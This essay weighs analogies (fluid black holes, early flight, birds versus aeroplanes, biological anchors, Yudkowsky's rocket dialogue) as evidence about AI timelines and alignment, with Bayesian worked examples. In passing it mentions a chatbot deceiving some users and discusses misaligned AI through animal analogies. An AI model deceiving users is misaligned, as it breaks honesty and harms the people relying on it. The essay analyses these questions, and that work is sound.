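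Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, reply that the argument begs the question. To apply a result about fluids to black holes, you have to assume that Hawking's equations describe black holes accurately. Physicists hoped to test that assumption by detecting the radiation. No experiment on a fluid can test it, because the fluid would behave the same way even if the equations were wrong about black holes.

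Nappo and Cangiotti (2025), in *What's so special about black hole simulations?*, think both sides go too far. They agree that universality is weak support, since the theorems behind it assume conditions that nobody has shown to hold for black holes. But they think the objection by Crowther and colleagues would also rule out good arguments. Galileo had no independent confirmation that light travels in straight lines on the Moon, and astronomers routinely use nearby stars to predict the properties of stars they can't reach. They think the experiments provide modest evidence because fluids and black holes are physically similar in relevant ways. *Beyond the limits of analogue experiments* (2022), a conference talk from the sceptical side, argues that we need independent support for the assumption that the two systems are of the same type, and that this problem goes beyond the usual worry about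 inferring the unobserved from the observed.

Crowther and colleagues are right that support for the link between fluids and black holes has to come from somewhere other than the experiments. But an experiment can provide evidence even when we aren't certain of the link, and those in the invented example provided some. The Bayesian model shows how much we would learn if the two systems were connected in that way, and Dardashti and colleagues acknowledge that it does not by itself prove that they are.

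Most analogies about AI lack even this kind of support, because nobody who argues from the Wright brothers or human evolution is collecting new results from them. Experiments on current AI systems come closer, if we treat those systems as stand-ins for more powerful ones, because they produce new evidence. People can reasonably disagree about how far that evidence applies to systems nobody has built.

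### What happens when advocates choose the cases

So far we have assumed that the source came to us by chance, or that someone picked it before knowing how it turned out. In practice, people usually know the outcome before they cite a case. A *selection effect* is the distortion caused by citing cases because they fit a conclusion one already holds.

Suppose you want to test the claim that powerful new technologies tend to cause a major disaster before anyone learns to control them, and you name one past technology before looking up its history. In this invented example, the probability that it caused such a disaster is 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.3 if the claim is false. Finding that it did cause one therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.3 = 2.

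Now suppose that an advocate of the claim can search ten independent technologies and tell you about any one that fits. The probability that none of them fits is 0.4¹⁰ if the claim is true and 0.7¹⁰ if it is false. So the likelihood ratio of hearing about a case that fits is

(1 − 0.4¹⁰) / (1 − 0.7¹⁰) = 0.9999 / 0.9718 ≈ 1.03.

The effect grows quickly with the number of cases the advocate can search:

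| Cases searched | Chance of finding a fit if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | A 20% probability becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 2.00 | 33% |
| 2 | 84% | 51% | 1.65 | 29% |
| 5 | 99% | 83% | 1.19 | 23% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 97% | 1.03 | 20.5% |

The evidence is weaker in the last row than in the first only because you would almost certainly have heard a similar story even if the claim were false. The case you hear about may be the same in both rows, and it may be accurate and the advocate honest.

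Reporting all ten results would recover much of the lost evidence. Each technology that fits multiplies the odds by 2, and each one that doesn't multiplies them by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. If six fit and four don't, the combined ratio is about 6.8, which raises a 20% probability to 63%. If three fit and seven don't, the ratio is about 0.16, and 20% falls to 4%. The advocate could write a gripping essay about a disaster in either case, and a reader who saw only the essay could not tell whether six technologies fit or three.

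In real searches, cases are rarely independent. Readers don't know how many cases an advocate considered, and the advocate often doesn't know either. Much of the searching is done from memory, which favours cases that resemble the target on the surface. Selection also happens within a single analogy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, an advocate will emphasize the similarities and a critic the differences, so the listed features can't be treated as a random sample.

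People seldom say how they arrived at an analogy, but the roboticist Rodney Brooks did in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, written in about 2020: "I started with the beliefs, and then found an analogy that works." He compared AI research since 1956 to early attempts at flight with balloons, kites and gliders. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was like the engine that made powered aircraft possible, and he expected it to transform the world as aeroplanes had. He compared human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which no winged aircraft can do however much engineers improve it. He thought it would take something based on different principles, as rockets are, and was a very long way off.

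By his own account, then, Brooks did not reach his view through the analogy, and it should do little to convince anyone else. If it had not fit, he could have looked for another. A reader commenting on his post suggested comparing AI to the synthesis of organic molecules instead. People once thought this was impossible without some vital force, but chemists learned to make more and more of the components of living things. That comparison fits the history of chemistry as well as Brooks's fits the history of flight, but it suggests steady progress towards human-level AI with no need to start again.

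Brooks may still have had good reasons for his beliefs. One, which his analogy makes clear, is that improving a method doesn't always overcome its limits. What AI systems have done since 2020 is much better evidence about whether deep learning has such a limit than anything in the history of aviation.

### Experts who said that people would never fly

Flight also provides the best-known argument for the opposite conclusion. Eminent scientists and *The New York Times* dismissed powered flight shortly before the Wright brothers achieved it, and the argument is that we should therefore pay little attention to people who dismiss advanced AI. The quotations used to support this argument vary a good deal in quality.

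The most famous example, Lord Kelvin's statement that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible, is probably not genuine. Many books and websites attribute it to him, and MacTutor dates it to 1895, but Today in Science History, a website that traces quotations, lists it as a misquotation with no known authentic source in those words. Kelvin did doubt that people would fly. MacTutor also quotes him as saying that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning", but he could have said that without thinking that physics ruled flight out.

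The astronomer Simon Newcomb made a strong but carefully worded claim. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quotes him as saying that no combination of known substances, known machines and known forms of force could make a practicable machine in which people would "fly long distances through the air". The Wrights' first flights were all under a thousand feet, so they did not refute this, but Harry Atwood's flight from St. Louis to New York in 1911 did. The claim fails even with the qualifier "known", because Atwood's aeroplane was mostly wood, cloth and wire with a petrol engine, all of which were familiar in 1903.

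Newcomb's mistake is instructive because he had an argument. If you double every dimension of a flying machine, its wing area increases fourfold but its weight increases eightfold. Weight therefore outgrows lift, and beyond some size the machine can't leave the ground. This shows that a given design has a maximum size at a given speed, but not that the maximum is too small to carry a person. Lift also increases with the square of speed, so a faster machine can carry more.

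The *Times* editorial, "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly", is genuine, and it was badly wrong. It estimated that a working flying machine would take "from one million to ten million years", as quoted in *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule*, an article from the Experimental Aircraft Association. The editorial appeared on 9 October 1903, two days after a machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, failed to fly, and 69 days before the Wrights flew.

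The editorial was itself an argument by analogy. Its author supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. Multiplying both figures by a thousand gives the range for engineers. IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years* explains the reasoning that because birds had needed innumerable generations, people with less suitable materials could hardly expect to do it faster. Nobody had shown that the two processes should take comparable amounts of time. People who use the editorial to warn against dismissing technology could equally use it to warn against analogies.

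The author made an absurd forecast about flying machines in general but was right that Langley's was a fiasco, as Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong* concedes. The machine did not fly until Glenn Curtiss redesigned it years later, and even then it barely flew.

To know how much evidence an expert dismissal provides, we would need to know how often experts dismiss things that turn out to be impossible and how often they dismiss things that turn out to be possible. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that experts dismiss 90% of the proposed machines that can't work and 30% of those that can. They would make many quotable errors, yet a dismissal would still have a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the machine not working. The famous errors about flight show only that experts sometimes dismiss machines that can work. We remember them because they were errors,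 and correct dismissals from the same period are rarely reprinted.

Some dismissals have been correct, such as that of perpetual motion machines, which would supply energy without limit. According to Physics World's *In praise of Lord Kelvin*, in the middle of the nineteenth century the theories of Joule and Carnot seemed to permit such machines. Kelvin's brother, the engineer James Thomson, made the key discovery that ruled them out. Physicists have rejected them ever since, and have been right every time. Enthusiasts for these machines still use the flight argument. *Historical Perspective*, which recounts Newcomb's error at length, is a page on a website about a perpetual motion wheel that Johann Bessler claimed to have built in the eighteenth century.

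Asking why an expert dismisses something makes more sense than citing other experts' mistakes. Physicists reject perpetual motion because it would violate laws that have survived every test. Newcomb's reason for dismissing flight was a calculation with a gap in it, and the remark about molecules of faith contains no reason. How much attention an expert who dismisses advanced AI deserves depends on her reason, which we can't learn from the history of flight.

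The flight example does support one conclusion: an old prediction that AI will never do something should count for nothing once an AI system has done it. *They Wouldn't Believe*, an account of how Americans received the news of the Wrights' success, attributes much of the public's disbelief to the scientists who had already explained why flight was impossible. Confidence in those experts was a poor reason to ignore reports of a machine that had actually flown.

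### Why a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever?

In his essay against most AI risk analogies, Matthew Barnett objects largely to how people select them. He collected examples from well-known people in the debate, who had compared AI to a superior alien species, an octopus, an engineered virus, a nuclear weapon and the sorcerer's apprentice. He thinks such comparisons establish almost nothing about how real AI systems will behave, but leave the audience with a vivid picture that people mistake for a model.

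Barnett's best example comes from an interview with Ajeya Cotra, who compared developing AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming when young, but it could tear your face off as an adult, however well you raise it. Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been equally valid. He accepts that the chimpanzee shows misalignment is logically possible, but he sees no reason to choose it over the retriever to show that misalignment is *plausible*, except that it is more frightening.

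People bred retrievers for many generations to be friendly and obedient, whereas a chimpanzee raised in a house is still a wild animal. So the chimpanzee suits someone who thinks training an AI is like raising an animal whose nature is already fixed, and the retriever suits someone who thinks training is more like breeding. Barnett's question is a good one because it exposes the assumption behind the choice of animal. To find out which view is right, we would have to study what training does to neural networks rather than study animals.

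Barnett recommends replacing analogies with detailed arguments about AI itself. In 2024, he also made a straightforward extrapolation from current trends. He expected people to train AI systems on human data, shape them deliberately to fill human roles, and inspect and select them. He also expected progress to be gradual, the systems to share many of our concepts, and oversight to increase as their effects grew.

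Several readers replied that extrapolating from present AI systems is also an argument by analogy. No one has a detailed theory of how future systems will think, so the extrapolation depends on judging that they will be like present ones in the ways that matter. Calling it "straightforward" takes that likeness for granted. Others pointed out that optimists rely on analogies too, for example when they argue that aligning an AI is like bringing up a child, but easier because developers have full access to the AI's weights. Some thought it impossible to reason about anything unfamiliar without analogies, and suggested using them to find ideas worth testing rather than to prove anything.

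These replies succeed against anyone who wants to abolish analogies, but Barnett accepts analogies as illustrations and objects to arguments that *depend* on them. Even if every forecast involves an analogy, it doesn't follow that all analogies are equally good. Developers will probably make the next generation of AI systems in much the same way as the present one, so we have reason to think that many of the same causes will be at work. Researchers can also run new experiments on present systems, and people have less freedom to choose a convenient source when the source is the target's immediate predecessor.

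Even so, an extrapolation leaves some room for selection. A chatbot may be patient with one user and deceive another, and a forecaster has to decide which behaviour to project. Barnett's question about the retriever applies here too. If someone predicts that AI will be safe because present systems are helpful, we can ask why she chose their helpfulness and not their failures. We can also ask whether she has any evidence that that helpfulness will persist in far more capable systems.

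## Birds and aeroplanes: natural designs as a guide to artificial ones

The experts who dismissed flight are a lesson in how far to trust experts. Another argument from the history of flight compares aeroplanes with birds. Birds flew long before people built aeroplanes, just as brains were intelligent long before people built computers. So the invention of the aeroplane may show how closely engineers have to copy a natural design, and perhaps even when they are likely to match it.

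### Flying without flapping

For a long time, people mainly used the comparison to argue against imitating nature. A machine passes the Turing test if a judge who exchanges written messages with it can't tell it from a person. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Hayes and Ford argued that this was a poor goal for AI research because a program would have to hide everything it did better than a person, which they compared to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. A Turing test for flight would require a machine to fly exactly as a bird does. No aircraft would pass, since none can land on a branch or scoop a fish out of the sea, though some can fly at three times the speed of sound. Guzey later turned this into a satire whose narrator is unimpressed by planes and rockets because they can do so few of the things birds can.

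According to Hayes and Ford, flight advanced quickly once engineers stopped imitating birds and divided the task into separate problems, such as lift, engine power and control. The principles these engineers found apply to both birds and aeroplanes. Ford (2019) suggested that the laws of thought apply to anything that reasons, just as the laws of aerodynamics apply to any wing. AI textbooks give a similar account of the history of flight.

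Early aircraft designers did study birds, although Hayes and Ford write that nobody discovered the aerofoil, the wing shape that produces lift, by looking at nature. The glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal began by building copies of birds' wings, especially storks', and measuring their lift. Greydanus writes in *The Stepping Stones of Flight* (2020) that these experiments took nearly twenty years and that the Wright brothers used the results to design their first glider. According to Hackaday's *The Wright Flyer* (2017), the Wrights also noticed that birds turn by changing the angle of their wing tips, and they balanced their own machines by twisting the wings.

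Other features of birds misled inventors. Most early designs had flapping wings, although a wing that provides both lift and thrust is very hard to build. Early designers also left out the vertical tail because birds don't have one. The radio series The Engines of Our Ingenuity explains that birds manage without it by constantly correcting their course, which no early aeroplane could do.

Inventors benefited from copying the shape and twist of a bird's wing but not its flapping, and they could learn this only by testing. The example is a good reply to the claim that a machine must copy the brain in detail to be intelligent, but it can't show which of the brain's features a machine does need.

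### Yudkowsky's warning about resemblance

The opposite mistake is to expect a machine to work because it looks like something that works. In *Failure by Analogy* (2008), Yudkowsky compares this to an alchemist who puts lemon glazing on lead, hoping it will turn into gold because gold is also yellow.

He was criticising the hope that artificial neural networks would be intelligent because brains are also networks of neurons. He thought the two had nothing in common except "the spiderwebby look", and asked why anyone should compare such a network to a human brain rather than an earthworm's. He suggested that perhaps brains owe their abilities to the selection pressure that shaped them, and consist of neurons only because no better material was available to evolution.

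Yudkowsky suggests asking people to explain why their machine will work without mentioning the thing it resembles. The Wright brothers could have answered that their wings would push air downwards, which would push the aeroplane up, and this would be true even if no bird had ever existed. But someone who expects a computer to be as intelligent as a person once it performs 10¹⁷ operations per second, because the brain performs that many, could not give a reason without mentioning the brain.

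Neural networks have since become the basis of the most capable AI systems. Their success doesn't make the argument that Yudkowsky attacked a good one, because earthworms have networks of neurons too, and the resemblance can't explain why some networks do so much more than others. But several readers told him that analogies are good at generating guesses, and this guess was right. The resemblance between networks and brains was a reason to run experiments, as was Franklin's list of similarities between lightning and electricity.

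### Why the brain's complexity is weak evidence

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses flight to discuss when people will build *transformative AI*. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* defines this as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". Kokotajlo argues that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that transformative AI is far away. He separately suggests that it may arrive at about the time computers match the brain, as aeroplanes arrived when engines matched birds' muscles.

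The complexity claim is a reply to people who list features of the brain that AI systems lack. For example, brains probably learn by a different procedure from artificial networks, and they contain supporting cells and chemical signals that have no counterpart in software. Kokotajlo took a list like this from a friend and rewrote it as a late nineteenth-century objection to flying machines. Birds flap, grow new feathers, and respond by instinct to tiny eddies in the air, and nobody knew how to make a machine do these things. These points were all true, but aeroplanes turned out not to need any of these abilities.

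The reasoning behind the claim is about evolution. Suppose that a very simple network ten times the size of the brain would be enough for transformative AI. Evolution would still have given us the complicated brains we have:

- A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy, make its owner less mobile, and be harder to give birth to.
- A childhood ten times longer would leave more time to be eaten before reproducing, so it is safer to be born with some instincts.
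- Natural selection tests millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway, so it finds clever refinements at little extra cost.
- An animal with a powerful brain but no instincts might not bother to reproduce.

We should expect a complex and efficient brain whether or not AI is easy to build. Suppose the probability of seeing such a brain is 95% if transformative AI is near and 98% if it is far off. These numbers are invented, but any two that are close together would give a similar result. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97, so someone who thought there was a 50% chance that AI is near should lower it to 49%.

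This argument's four points about evolution would be just as strong if the essay didn't mention aeroplanes. Birds are only an example of how evolution produces designs more complicated than engineers need.

The complexity claim also leaves room for better objections. Kokotajlo says that a sceptic should pick some property of the brain and argue that transformative AI needs it, and that developers won't be able to provide it soon after their networks are large enough. His example is that people learn from far less data than AI systems do. This alone proves little, since aeroplanes work well even though a bird that used energy as wastefully would soon die. But a sceptic could add that an AI which runs companies or designs chips can't learn by making millions of mistakes, that decades of research haven't closed the gap in data efficiency, and that larger networks are closing it too slowly. Kokotajlo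 thinks this is a good form of argument but wasn't persuaded by it. In 1895 someone could have argued just as plausibly that flying machines needed a bird's efficiency, or that the problem of control would take decades to solve.

### Engines and muscles

The parity claim, unlike the complexity claim, depends on the history of flight. Kokotajlo guessed that the important quantity for flight was an engine's power per unit of weight, and that people had flown soon after engines matched bird muscle. While writing the essay, he looked up the Wrights' engine and found that it was close to bird muscle. A research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, then collected figures for engines throughout the period. The engines improved steadily, and the first flights came at about the time they matched bird muscle.

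The data have several gaps. Nanjajjar couldn't find the power or weight of many engines. For most of the steam engines he had only the weight of the whole locomotive, so their power-to-weight ratios look worse than they were. The figure for muscle comes from one species of bird. Kokotajlo doubts that better data would change the picture much, and his guess is some evidence because he made it before he saw the numbers. But he had already chosen flight as his example, and he knew when the Wrights flew.

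There is a good physical reason why power and weight matter. In level flight at a steady speed, lift equals weight and thrust equals drag. The power needed is drag times speed, so

power / weight = speed / (lift / drag).

Wilbur Wright (1901), in *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, reported that the brothers' 1900 glider supported 52 pounds with a horizontal pull of 8.5 pounds, so its lift was about six times its drag. At 30 miles per hour, a machine with that ratio needs one horsepower for every 76 pounds of weight, ignoring propeller losses and the drag of a pilot. The engineer Octave Chanute, introducing Wright's lecture, said that the lightest steam engine of fifteen years earlier weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. That engine would have made up almost four fifths of the machine's weight, leaving little for the wings and pilot. By 1901, some steam engines weighed 10 pounds per horsepower,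 which would be 13% of the machine's weight.

The equation also shows that a better engine can keep a machine with a worse ratio of lift to drag in the air, which makes the designer's job easier. Kokotajlo thinks that with engines a hundred times more powerful for their weight, somebody would have flown even without the Wrights' insights. He makes the same point about AI, arguing that a particular design that fails may still fail when made bigger, but that being able to use larger networks and longer training makes it easier to find *some* design that works.

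The power an aircraft needs depends on its speed and lift-to-drag ratio, neither of which has to match a bird's. The equation for that power doesn't include bird muscle. A bird shows that a certain amount of power is enough to fly something shaped like a bird. Early aeroplanes needed a similar amount partly by coincidence.

Wright told his audience that people already knew how to build good enough wings and engines, and had only balancing and steering left to solve. In the 1890s a machine weighing 8,000 pounds had lifted itself off the ground, but it failed because nobody could control it. Lilienthal had learned to balance his gliders by shifting his body, but he spent only about five hours in the air in five years of practice, and then died in a fall. The Wrights solved the problem with twisting wings, a movable surface in front, and a lot of gliding practice.

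If Wright was correct, engines powerful enough for flight existed about ten years before he and his brother flew. Kokotajlo can accept this, because he thinks insight and experiment determined who would invent the aeroplane but not in which decade. An error of ten years is small for a forecast made in 1850, but large for somebody who wants to know whether AI will arrive in this decade or the next.

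### Nuclear fusion and other natural counterparts

One reader of the essay proposed nuclear fusion as a counter-example. The Sun is a natural fusion reactor, and the important quantities seem to be temperature, pressure and control of the hot gas. Experimental reactors passed the temperature of the Sun's core decades ago, but there are still no fusion power stations. Someone who used the parity claim to predict them would have expected them far too early.

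Kokotajlo first replied that the Sun's size also mattered, because a star, unlike a small reactor, can hold itself together. Another reader pointed out that the Sun produces very little power for its volume, so a useful reactor has to do much better. Kokotajlo agreed that the Sun was a poor comparison for a power station, and concluded that fusion was therefore no objection to his method.

This reply is reasonable, but people can explain why fusion is different only because they know a lot about fusion reactors. In 2021 nobody knew nearly as much about transformative AI, so nobody could be sure that matching the brain was the right target. If we can exclude each case where parity failed once we understand why, the remaining cases will always support the claim.

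Living cells are another natural counterpart. They are tiny machines that copy themselves, and engineers have nothing similar. A reader argued that even a printer able to place every atom exactly would leave most of the problem of making such a machine unsolved, because engineers still wouldn't know what to build.

Kokotajlo wanted someone to investigate many cases in which people tried to build something with an obvious natural counterpart. If flight turned out to be typical, he would count that as strong evidence that transformative AI was near. Forecasters have compared the efficiency of natural and artificial designs and found that the artificial ones usually do worse, but those comparisons are not a record of when inventors succeeded. Without such a record, we have one case that fits and one that arguably doesn't, and we don't know what proportion of all cases fit. Kokotajlo himself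 calls flight weak evidence for the parity claim, which seems right.

### Biological anchors

The most detailed attempt to forecast AI from the brain hardly relies on the analogy with flight. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra wrote a report for Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, on when transformative AI would arrive. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she treated computing power as the main bottleneck. She first estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such a system, and then when somebody would be able and willing to pay for them.

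For the first step she used several *biological anchors*, which are guesses based on the amount of computation in nature. Her median estimates in 2020 included the following:

| Anchor | What training has to match | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation in one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a network as powerful as the brain, with quick feedback on each attempt | 10³¹ |
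| Genome | Training a network as powerful as the brain, but with only about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has information, and with very slow feedback | 3 × 10³³ |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

Two other neural network anchors assumed that training would take more compute than in the short-horizon one, because feedback would be slower. Cotra gave each anchor a weight and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low. The lifetime anchor is the closest to Kokotajlo's parity claim, and she gave it only 5%, according to a textbook by the French AI safety centre CeSIA.

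For the second step she projected the price of computing, the amount developers would spend, and *algorithmic progress*, meaning improvements in method that achieve the same result with less computing. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052, and almost 80% by 2100.

Yudkowsky replied with *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary debate between himself and several generations of forecasters. He pointed out that people had made this kind of forecast before. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second and predicted that by about 2010 supercomputers would match it and strong AI would follow. The supercomputers arrived in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. Yudkowsky also recalled Charles Platt's joke that forecasters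 always put strong AI thirty years away, which is roughly where Cotra's median fell.

His main objection is that brains and computers use resources in completely different ways. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when we can supply a computer with 20 watts. He sees no better reason to compare operations than to compare watts. He thinks the date AI arrives depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing it takes to build AI at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the available computing on a graph, but they know very little about the other two.

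He also doubted Cotra's assumption that better methods would halve the computing needed for a given result every two or three years. If that had been true in the past, the methods of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players a decade later, with only 8 to 16 times as much computing. Yudkowsky thought this was absurd. Researchers find entirely new methods, and he expected them to do so again well before 2050.

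Yudkowsky's comparison with watts proves less than he thinks. More electricity can improve an AI system only by powering more computing. Training a larger neural network for longer usually gives better results, and researchers had measured this before Cotra wrote her report. Computing is to AI roughly what engine power was to flight, in that it makes up for imperfect design. That is a good reason to base forecasts on computing, but it doesn't tell us how much computing is enough, so Yudkowsky's objection to using the brain to estimate that amount stands.

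Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran Open Philanthropy, defended the report in the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He thinks the anchors are useful for setting limits on AI timelines, even if they can't pinpoint a date. For example, developers who could afford to repeat all the computation in evolution would presumably be able to produce intelligence somehow. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* casts doubt on even this limit, because developers might also have to simulate the world in which animals evolved, which would take far more computing resources than storing text or running an Atari game.

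### Climbing a tree to reach the Moon

A sceptic can accept that AI systems improve with more computing power and still deny that they are approaching human intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, compared its progress with climbing a tree to reach the Moon. A commenter on Slashdot's *Is AI Development Moving In the Wrong Direction?* adds that teams of climbers may report "consistent progress" as they get further up the tree, but will never reach the Moon without a radical change in methods.

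Brooks, who compared building human-level AI to reaching the Moon, adds that we don't know how much gravity we have to escape. If the Earth were twice as wide and just as dense, its gravity would be twice as strong, and today's chemical rockets probably couldn't put people into orbit. Similarly, intelligence might be much harder to build than our progress so far suggests.

Climbing a tree to reach the Moon is a good illustration of how progress can be real and still never reach the goal, but it isn't evidence that AI is in that position. The climb fails because trees have a maximum height and the Moon is much further away, which we know without the analogy. Nobody knows the corresponding facts about AI. Early reports of steady progress are about equally likely whether AI is like climbing the tree or like climbing a ladder that does reach the roof, so they provide almost no evidence for one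 comparison over the other.

The two comparisons differ only in what happens later. If AI research is like climbing a tree, progress should stop well short of the goal. Each time progress continues past a point where a sceptic expected it to stop, the tree comparison becomes less plausible. But Dreyfus's comparison doesn't specify the tree's height, so a sceptic can always say that the climbers haven't reached the top yet.

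### What had happened by late 2026

Alexander returned to Cotra's forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) and concluded that she was right about most of what her critics doubted. AI improved largely because companies built enormous data centres, and her predictions of spending and computing prices were close. Her mistake was to assume that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when they became about 200% more efficient each year.

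Cotra had warned that she had researched this part least. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown, who found that a 2019 program needed about 44 times less computing than a 2012 one to reach the same accuracy, which implies that the computing needed halved every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress on transformative AI would be slower, so she chose a longer halving time. But methods improve faster on hard tasks, because researchers have more left to discover, and recognising those images had become easy.

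The error had a large effect because growth compounds. *Effective computing*, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the methods, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, when forecasters had expected 3.6. A ten-billion-fold increase takes 18 years at the expected rate and less than ten at the actual rate. In 2023 Tom Davidson updated Cotra's model to include AI that helps to improve AI, which gave a median of 2043. When John Crox later put the real growth rates into Davidson's model, the median moved to 2030.

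Yudkowsky's predictions had mixed results. He expected AI sooner than Cotra did, and he now looks right about that. But he expected this because he thought researchers would find a fundamentally new approach, and Alexander thinks nobody had found one by early 2026. Yudkowsky also suspected that a scaled-up GPT-type network would level off not very far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. AI systems have since gone far beyond GPT-4. However, his guess was about the exact GPT design with 2021 training techniques, and some of the later gains came from new techniques, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

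The parity claim is harder to check because estimates of the brain's computing vary so much. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so we can multiply an estimate of the brain's operations per second by a billion to find how much computing a training run would need to match a human lifetime. The last training run in Cotra's calculations, for GPT-3 in 2020, took about 10²³ operations. Alexander reports that actual computing for training, without counting better methods, grew by 3.6 times a year. If we apply that rate from 2020 onwards, we get these dates:

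| Estimate of the brain | Operations to match a lifetime | When the largest training runs match it |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec: 10¹³ per second | 10²² | Before 2020 |
| Ray Kurzweil: 2 × 10¹⁶ per second | 2 × 10²⁵ | About 2024 |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor | 10²⁸ | About 2029 |

The same calculation puts the largest training runs of late 2026 between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations. That is well past parity by Moravec's or Kurzweil's estimate, but well short of it by Cotra's. Kokotajlo deliberately left the milestone vague in his essay, but told a reader in 2021 that AI had "pretty much" reached it. Researchers can weigh a bird's muscle and measure its power, but nobody can do the equivalent for the brain.

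AI has become much more capable over the same period. In 2020, AI systems could do little work that would take a person more than a few minutes. Alexander wrote in early 2026 that they were about to manage tasks that take a person a day, and by the end of the year they often completed software tasks of that length or longer. They still couldn't carry out scientific research entirely without people, the sort of ability Karnofsky and Cotra had in mind. So the forecasts for transformative AI, including the one for 2030, can't be judged yet.

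People who expected computing to drive progress have made much better predictions than people who expected neural networks to get stuck. Dreyfus deserves some credit, because he was mainly criticising programs that follow explicit rules, and the great advances came from a different method. But anyone who applied his comparison to neural networks in 2020 expected a limit that has not appeared in six years of rapid growth. The claim that AI does not need the brain's complexity has also held up well. AI systems now do difficult work without the supporting cells, chemical signals and self-repair that sceptics listed, just as aeroplanes fly without feathers.

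Very little of this success came from the analogy with flight. Cotra's best predictions came from trends in computing and from experiments on neural networks, and the complexity claim came from thinking about evolution. When a reader questioned whether engines were a good guide to computers, Kokotajlo replied that he didn't need historical cases to show that more computing makes AI easier to build. Only the parity claim depends on the analogy with flight, and its date can't be checked until someone knows how much computing the brain does.

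## Aiming a rocket: whether theory must come before construction

Kokotajlo and Cotra wanted to know when people will build powerful AI. Yudkowsky has used rockets to argue about whether anyone will be able to direct such a system at a goal. He makes this argument most fully in "The Rocket Alignment Problem", a fictional dialogue from 2018, which suggests that AI researchers may lack a basic theory they need. People often confuse it with two other rocket arguments, one that an unaimed rocket will almost certainly miss the Moon and another that surprises in rocketry are rarely pleasant.

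### Rockets without Newton

The dialogue takes place in a world where people have aeroplanes and are thinking about rockets, but nobody has discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Alfonso has heard that "spaceplanes" might attack cities or be possessed by evil spirits. Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, which shares its initials with Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). She worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon when it launches won't get there, and that nobody knows where to point it instead.

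Alfonso suggests aiming at where the Moon will be when the rocket arrives, but Beth has already considered this and is fairly sure it fails too. When she asks him to sketch the path, he says it goes from the Earth to the Moon. He expects the pilot to keep the Moon in view and steer back whenever the rocket drifts off course, but Beth suspects steering fins stop working at great heights.

Beth's institute is working on the much simpler problem of how to fire a cannonball so that it keeps circling a perfectly round Earth with no atmosphere. Alfonso objects that nobody is going to fire rockets out of cannons. Beth agrees, but says that anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it.

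Newton's physics solves it in one line. A ball moving at speed *v* in a circle of radius *R* accelerates towards the centre at *v*²/*R*. Gravity near the ground provides an acceleration *g*, so a ball fired horizontally stays in orbit if *v*²/*R* = *g*, which gives

*v* = √(*gR*) = √(9.8 × 6,370,000) ≈ 7,900 metres per second.

No cannon can fire a ball that fast, but the same physics also describes the paths of satellites and Moon rockets.

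Yudkowsky's colleagues had published an earlier version of the comparison in 2015. That essay, MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, makes it fairly clear what the elements stand for:

| Rockets | AI |
|---|---|
| Getting off the ground and into space | Making AI systems more capable |
| Strong materials, escape systems and life support | Safety engineering, such as making software easier to inspect and helping it fail gracefully |
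| Choosing where on the Moon to land | Deciding what to use a powerful AI for |
| Finding a path that leads to the Moon | Alignment |
| The cannonball that keeps circling the Earth | Reasoning procedures that approve of the way they reason, so that an AI could rebuild itself and keep its goals |
| Calculus, which Beth's colleagues are groping towards by adding up tiny arrows | A theory of logical uncertainty |

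*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about things that follow from what you already know. For example, arithmetic determines whether a particular 300-digit number is prime, but you may have no idea of the answer until you do the calculation. The standard theory of rational choice ignores this, because it assumes that a rational agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. No real computer does, so the theory doesn't describe any AI that people could build. MIRI wanted a theory of logical uncertainty for the same reason that Beth wants calculus, to be able to describe the path at all, and not because it expected an AI to cause a disaster by mishandling prime numbers.

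### A gap that nobody notices

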